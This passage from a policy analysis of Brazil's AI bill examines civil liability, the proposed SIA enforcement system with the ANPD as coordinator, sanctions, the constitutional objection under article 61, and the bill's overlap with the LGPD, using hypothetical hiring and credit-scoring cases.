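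In its explanatory statement, the commission tied this to the bill's risk-based design and insisted on full compensation however autonomous the system was. This reason is coherent, but it does not answer Schreiber's claim that existing law was enough.

The two-part rule met some of the panel's concerns. It avoided a single standard, and Rosenvald had spoken favourably of presumed fault for low-risk activities. But it worked badly for Sampaio's doctor. Health care was on the high-risk list, so a doctor who used diagnostic software would be strictly liable as its operator. Article 29 left consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code, which makes doctors liable only for fault. But it did so "without prejudice" to the AI law, so a court could have applied either standard.

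### Liability in the Senate's text

Senators replaced the commission's rule with references to existing law. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes the articles now before the Chamber. Article 35 leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code, and article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. To decide which liability rule applies, a judge must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the parties already have their own liability rule. The doctor's position is clearer under this test. On the whole, the Senate's text is closer to the panel's advice than the commission's draft was.

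Mulholland nevertheless calls it a setback, although she told the commission in 2022 that using existing rules was the most suitable course. The two positions are partly compatible, because she had expected existing rules to lead to strict liability, and article 36 does not guarantee that.

Her main argument is that the commission's rule encouraged companies to assess and document risks before anyone got hurt. This is only partly right. Under strict liability, a company pays even if its records are perfect, so the rule encourages it to prevent harm rather than to keep records. Records help more under presumed fault, where a company can use them to prove it took care. The Senate also kept separate duties for high-risk systems, so prevention does not depend on liability alone.

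Mulholland's warning that judges will reach inconsistent results is better supported. She describes a São Paulo case in which a professional announcer said that an advertisement made with AI had used his voice without permission. The trial court dismissed the claim, but in October 2024 the appeal court annulled that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland sees the case as an example of judges filling a gap that Congress should have closed. It also shows that general law can give a victim a hearing, though only after an appeal. She further suggests that the change serves companies opposed to stricter liability, but she infers this from the wording, not from evidence of who asked for it.

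### A rejected job application

Suppose an employer buys software that screens job applications. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with career breaks. It rejects a qualified woman who spent two years caring for a child, and nobody at the company reads her application.

The 2023 bill classified recruitment software as high risk. The developer had to classify it before sale, and both companies had to test it, check it for discriminatory bias and provide human oversight. The impact assessment should have revealed that a seemingly neutral rule about career breaks puts women at a disadvantage. The bill did not clearly divide this work between the two companies, so each might have assumed the other had done it.

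Under the bill, an employer had to tell a job candidate beforehand that software would assess her. If she was rejected, she could demand an explanation, correct wrong data, contest the result and ask for a human review. If the employer had already filled the post, she could also argue that the decision was hard to reverse and that a person should have made it.

To get compensation, she would have had to prove that the software harmed her and what she lost, but not that anyone was careless. That would have been difficult because the employer might have hired someone else anyway. The employer and the developer would each have paid only its share, so she might have had to sue both to recover everything.

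The November 2024 version still listed work among the high-risk uses of AI, in article 14. Senator Izalci Lucas had proposed deleting it, but Gomes kept it and added support for worker training to another part of the bill. A job candidate could therefore demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review. The developer and the employer would have separate duties, making it harder for each to blame the other. The preliminary assessment, however, would be voluntary.

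Compensation is less predictable under the Senate's text. The candidate has not bought anything from the employer, so her claim would probably fall under the Civil Code. A judge could treat automated screening as a risky activity and apply strict liability. The high-risk label would support that reading. Otherwise the claim would depend on fault, and the companies could defend themselves by showing, for example, that they had carefully tested the software for bias against women.

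Article 37 would help her in either case. A judge must shift the burden of proof to the defendants if the victim is poorly placed to obtain evidence or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Under the LGPD, a judge "may" do this but does not have to. The new rule covers all the conditions for liability, including causation. The 2023 bill removed the need to prove fault in high-risk cases but did not shift the burden on causation. General rules on joint liability might also let her claim the full amount from either company. A candidate who cannot see inside the software may find it harder to prove why it rejected her than to prove carelessness, so the Senate's text could serve her better in that respect than the jurists' draft.

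## Oversight, enforcement and the link to data protection law

On 13 May 2022, after hearing from liability lawyers, the commission of jurists discussed who should enforce an AI law and how. Alves, who moderated this panel with Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, said it was one of the panels he had worked hardest to put together. He explained his view of enforcement more clearly in his closing remarks than in his 2023 testimony to the senators.

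### Six answers on who should enforce the law

The panel compared two methods of enforcement. Under command and control, a regulator sets rules and punishes companies that break them. Under responsive regulation, the regulator starts with advice and warnings, and turns to heavier penalties when a company keeps breaking the rules. The speakers also had to say whether a new regulator, an existing one or several at once should oversee AI. The transcript published by Senado Federal shows broad agreement on using several.

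Fernando Filgueiras of the Federal University of Minas Gerais opposed a single AI agency because AI is a tool with many purposes. He compared creating one to regulating the screwdriver instead of the car. He argued that the competition authority, Cade, should deal with algorithms that help companies fix prices, that the health authorities should deal with medical systems, and that a national council or authority could coordinate them.

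Two speakers from business groups largely agreed. Andriei Gutierrez wanted a committee of government bodies to set the risk categories and sector regulators to apply them. Rony Vainzof of the commerce federation Fecomercio also proposed industry codes of conduct, which public authorities could later recognise.

Raquel Saraiva of IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, did not want Brazil to create another authority for each new technology. She thought the courts could deal with breaches, and preferred a council with equal representation for government, companies, civil society and academics. She added that under PL 21/2020 a regulator would have nothing to enforce.

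Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil warned against copying responsive regulation from richer countries. This approach relies partly on civil society groups and researchers to put pressure on companies, and in Brazil many of them are short of money. He also insisted that responsive regulation never meant giving up the power to punish.

Only Paloma Mendes Saldanha, who represented an association for the public governance of personal data, asked for a dedicated, independent regulator. The regulator would work with existing agencies and reserve its harshest penalties for repeat offenders.

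Members of the commission then questioned the sector-by-sector model. D'Almeida asked whether a health regulator might sacrifice privacy to get better medicine, and Gutierrez and Saldanha accepted that sector interests were a risk. Clara Iglesias Keller noted that Brazilian councils usually only give advice. Estela Aranha raised the most difficult problem, that only ten sectors of the economy had regulatory agencies. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would have no obvious regulator.

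### Alves on enforcement

Alves asked the speakers what a regulator would supervise, and whether the law should define each offence precisely, describe offences in general terms, or leave the details to the regulator. He also asked whether the constitution allowed the commission to propose a new authority or give new tasks to existing ones. Filgueiras and Vainzof would have relied on the sanctions sector regulators already had, while Zanatta and Saldanha wanted administrative penalties for AI. Nobody answered the constitutional question, which became important three years later.

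In his closing remarks, Alves disagreed with Vainzof's recommendation of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, as a model. Alves called it a magnificent law and thought the public debate behind it had been even better than the one on the LGPD. But he said its sanctions had failed because the law did not name a body to apply them. Judges had decided that this was their role, the executive had not settled whether it should act, and the implementing decree had not solved the problem.

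He was also worried about plans to have courts impose the penalties in PL 2630, a bill on disinformation, though he admitted he had not read its latest version. He cited Domingos Farinho of the University of Lisbon, who had argued that legislators should choose the enforcement body when they write a law. Otherwise, courts may end up doing the regulator's job.

This is a stronger argument than the one about courts that Alves made to the senators in 2023, because a regulator with a clear mandate can at least act before a case reaches a judge. The Marco Civil supports his claim that a law should specify who applies its penalties, but it doesn't show whether that body should be new or existing, or whether one body should do the whole job. Alves did not name a specific body that day. He was then a member of the CNPD, the advisory council of the ANPD, so he had a tie to one of the possible choices.

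He later returned to the subject in a fourteen-page chapter on the bill's enforcement mechanisms, written with Victor Marcel Pinheiro, who had supported his question about sanctions at the panel. The chapter appears in *Inteligência Artificial* (Bioni, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a 37-chapter collection that Alves edited with Bioni, Mendes and Cueva. The electoral court's digital library has the table of contents and part of the preface but not the chapter, so his conclusions can't be determined from it. The editors finished the book in September 2025, so the chapter may discuss the version of the bill that the Senate passed.

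### How the SIA would work

The 2023 bill left the choice of regulator to the executive. Articles 32 and 33 required it to designate a "competent authority" as the central body for applying the law. Article 34 required this authority and the sector regulators to coordinate.

Gomes's first substitute text, of April 2024, combined the powers of sector bodies such as the telecoms regulator Anatel and the Central Bank under a coordinating authority, which the executive would still choose. ANPD (2024) supported this hybrid design and proposed itself as the coordinating authority. The text the Senate passed in December put the ANPD in charge of coordinating the SIA, the national system of AI regulation and governance, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

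The Senate's design works roughly like this:

1. A sector regulator supervises AI in its own field. The Central Bank, for example, would supervise the AI that banks use.
2. Where an activity has no regulator, the ANPD fills the gap, with full powers to make rules, inspect and punish.
3. The ANPD coordinates the system to keep the rules of different regulators consistent.

Brasil de Fato described the system's own role as residual, because existing agencies would do most of the regulating. This answers Aranha's objection, since a company that sells recruitment software would have a regulator. It also partly answers D'Almeida, because a body from outside the health sector would have a say in what the health regulator does.

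In November 2024, Gomes gave sector authorities more say over how companies report serious incidents and register high-risk systems. He rejected an amendment that would have required an impact analysis for every new regulation, partly because the bill already provided for such analyses in many places. Senator Laércio Oliveira then proposed three seats in the SIA for business confederations, according to the rapporteur's later opinion, published by Senado Federal.

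The design is weakest when two regulators disagree. For example, the Central Bank might think a lender needs postcodes to predict who will repay, while the ANPD thinks postcodes work as a proxy for race. Article 55-K of the LGPD helps here, because it gives the ANPD's powers precedence over those of other public bodies on the protection of personal data. But it does not help in a dispute about the safety of a mining robot, where the SIA depends mainly on cooperation and a coordinator without final authority may have to negotiate for a long time. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) devoted about twenty pages of its proposals for improving the bill to the SIA, more than to any other subject.

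### The constitutional problem

Under article 61 of the constitution, only the president can introduce certain bills about the organisation of the executive. A senator introduced PL 2338, and the Senate's text gives new tasks to the ANPD, an executive body. Naming the ANPD made the law clearer, but also easier to challenge under article 61. The jurists had reduced this risk by letting the executive choose the authority.

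The government responded with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which creates a similar SIA. According to CGI.br, the internet steering committee, the government did this to avoid the defect. The precaution makes sense because Brazil's Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not cure a bill that the wrong person introduced. Without the government's bill, a company fined by the ANPD could argue that the agency never validly received the power to fine it.

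The government introduced its bill in the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The bill's SIA would include the ANPD, a committee of experts, a committee of civil society representatives and a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence. The text in Presidência da República (2026) makes this council the highest body for AI policy. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD.

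This arrangement weakens one of the main reasons for choosing the ANPD. The agency could decide individual cases independently but might have to follow a policy set by a council on which ministers outnumber it five to one. Some political direction is reasonable, since elected governments should decide how much to invest in AI or which industries to support. But ministers could use general policy to discourage the agency from investigating a company they favour or a ministry's own system.

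### Sanctions and maximum fines

Article 36 of the 2023 bill gave the regulator six sanctions:

- a warning
- a fine
- publication of the offence
- exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years
- suspension of the AI system, in part or in full, temporarily or permanently
- a ban on processing certain databases

The regulator could combine sanctions or apply them step by step, depending on factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the company's good faith and how quickly it corrected the problem. For banned uses of AI, companies faced at least a fine and a suspension. The bill therefore allowed responsive regulation for all but the worst offences, which required command and control.

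The fine could reach 2% of the company's or group's annual revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million for each offence. That limit applies once revenue reaches R$2.5 billion, so a bank with revenue of R$100 billion would risk at most 0.05% of its revenue for each offence. Large companies would probably fear a suspension more than a fine. Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* gives the same figures for the version the Senate passed, in which the sanctions are in article 50.

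Under the Senate's text, carrying out the voluntary preliminary risk assessment can count in a company's favour when a regulator sets its penalty. CGI.br wants to make the assessment compulsory, since a company can hardly follow rules that depend on risk without first checking the risk. It suggests a simpler procedure for small companies and low-impact systems. This approach seems better than offering a lighter penalty, which is little incentive for a company that does not expect to get caught.

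Senators also disagreed about whether to punish a company under several laws for the same conduct. In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, Senator Esperidião Amin proposed that regulators should not add the AI law's sanctions to those in the LGPD or the Consumer Defence Code. Gomes rejected several amendments on this subject. Amin's concern about fairness was reasonable, since a company could receive two maximum fines for one mistake. But his wording also covered civil sanctions, which might have made it harder for victims to claim compensation. The 2023 bill was more moderate, keeping the other laws in force and requiring the regulator to take account of penalties already imposed for the same act.

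### Where the bill meets the LGPD

The LGPD already regulates a good deal of AI. At the commission's international seminar on 10 June 2022, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, compared it with the European Union's data protection law (Senado Federal, *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). With some exceptions, the European law prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Article 20 of the LGPD permits such decisions but lets people ask for a review and for information about the criteria. If a company withholds this information as a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

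The right in article 20 has two gaps. It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer also does not have to be human, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, after Congress had voted for it. The jurists' draft closed both gaps, but the Senate's text keeps the right to human review only for high-risk systems.

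The LGPD and the AI bill also provide for different impact studies. Under the LGPD, the ANPD can ask a company for a report on how its use of personal data affects people's rights. The bill's algorithmic impact assessment covers the whole AI system, including its accuracy and physical safety. A company could do much of the work for both at once, but would still need to answer two sets of questions.

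Training an AI model on personal data requires a legal ground under the LGPD, such as consent or the company's legitimate interest. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI, and lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The LGPD is particularly important during training because Gomes exempted most pre-release development and testing from the AI bill. In August 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved PL 6706/25, which applies data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. The LGPD already applies to personal data used this way, so the bill may mostly confirm existing law.

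The AI bill adds most where the LGPD does not apply. Gutierrez mentioned machines that choose which tomatoes to pick and systems that look for oil in deep water, neither of which needs personal data. An AI system that monitors a mining dam could kill people if it failed, even if it processed no personal data.

Zanfir-Fortuna described another limit of data protection law. A company in Hungary had used AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls so that it could call the angriest customers back first. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the company about €650,000, but the system's developer faced no consequences. (Vainzof had told the May panel about a similar Hungarian case involving a bank.) The Brazilian bill also gives developers duties, so a regulator could act against both the developer and the company using the system.

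### A bank's credit score

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants on payment history, income and postcode. A street vendor with a good payment record gets a low score, and the bank turns her down without anyone looking at her application. The 2023 bill classified credit scoring as high risk. Under the Senate's text, the stronger duties would apply only if the software falls within the revised high-risk list or regulators add it.

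| Question | LGPD | AI bill | Likely regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the bank use her data? | Yes, with a legal ground such as credit protection | Bank must also respect data protection law | ANPD |
| Can she challenge the score? | She can ask for a review, but not necessarily by a person | Human review if the system is high risk | ANPD and Central Bank |
| Who studies the risks? | Bank, if the ANPD requests an impact report | Algorithmic impact assessment if the system is high risk | ANPD and Central Bank |
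| Is the software company responsible? | Only if it processes personal data | Yes, as the developer | Central Bank or ANPD |

Consumer protection bodies could also act if the bank misled her. The Central Bank would have its own reason to check the model, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can lose a lot of money.

The street vendor should probably start with the ANPD, since article 20 expressly covers decisions about a person's credit profile. If the agency found that the use of postcodes put Black applicants at a disadvantage, it could act under the LGPD while the Central Bank investigated the same model under the AI law. The two could share their evidence and agree on a remedy, but they could also give the bank different instructions.

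It is less clear who would supervise the software company. It does not lend money, so the Central Bank might have no authority over it. The ANPD, as the residual regulator, could then supervise the software company while the Central Bank supervised the bank, although both would be examining the same software. The SIA would need a rule for such cases, because many companies buy their AI from a supplier outside their own sector.

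### Is the ANPD the right coordinator?

By late 2026 the ANPD was an autonomous agency and could already fine companies under the LGPD and suspend their use of personal data. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026) argue in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados* that its change of status increased its capacity for enforcement. The agency still had no general power over AI, because Congress had passed neither PL 2338 nor the government's companion bill.

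The case for the ANPD rests mainly on its experience across sectors. It deals with hospitals, shops and banks, and its job is to protect the people whose data they use, so it should be less likely than a sector regulator to put an industry's convenience first. Gutierrez and Vainzof opposed a central AI regulator, but Gutierrez saw article 20 as a reason to involve the ANPD in questions of bias, and Vainzof praised its cooperation with other authorities. CGI.br, whose members come from government, business, civil society and academia, supports the ANPD as coordinator. The ANPD's own endorsement carries less weight, since the bill would increase its power and, as the ANPD notes, its director Miriam Wimmer helped draft it.

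Saraiva's objection from 2022 still stands, since AI covers much more than personal data. A privacy expert may not know how to test a dam's monitoring system. The Senate's design reduces this problem by leaving mines to the mining regulator, but the ANPD would still need enough technical knowledge to notice another regulator's mistakes.

The agency is trying to acquire that knowledge. In July 2026 it was hiring consultants through five calls for technical studies on subjects including AI, child protection and digital advertising, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital* (2026). Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that by September it was also setting up an AI centre to train staff and improve its infrastructure. Lucas Anjos, who heads technological innovation at the agency,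 said AI was already a major concern for its enforcement staff, whatever happened to the bills in Congress. These preparations are sensible, but they don't yet give the agency the capacity to supervise AI across the economy.

The ANPD also has plenty of other work. It enforces the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children online, and ANPD (2026) lists children, AI, biometrics and the rights of data subjects among the themes for its 2027–2028 agenda. Coutinho (2026) reported in *Senado avança com projeto que amplia poderes da ANPD para fiscalizar vazamentos* that in June 2026 a Senate committee backed a bill spelling out the agency's powers to check companies' security and punish them after data leaks. Together, these other tasks could occupy the same inspectors the agency needs for AI.

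The ANPD may also have to compete with other parts of the government. In September 2026, technology companies feared that a new Justice Ministry initiative would reduce the ANPD's role in regulating digital platforms (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*). Companies may have selfish reasons to prefer one regulator, but they also have a legitimate interest in knowing whose rules to follow.

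The realistic alternatives to the ANPD look worse. A new AI agency would need the same scarce experts, would start with no experience, and would still have to work out its relationship with the ANPD whenever a system used personal data. Leaving everything to the sector regulators would bring back the gap Aranha identified. Congress has good reason to choose the ANPD, provided the agency gets more staff and money along with its new duties.
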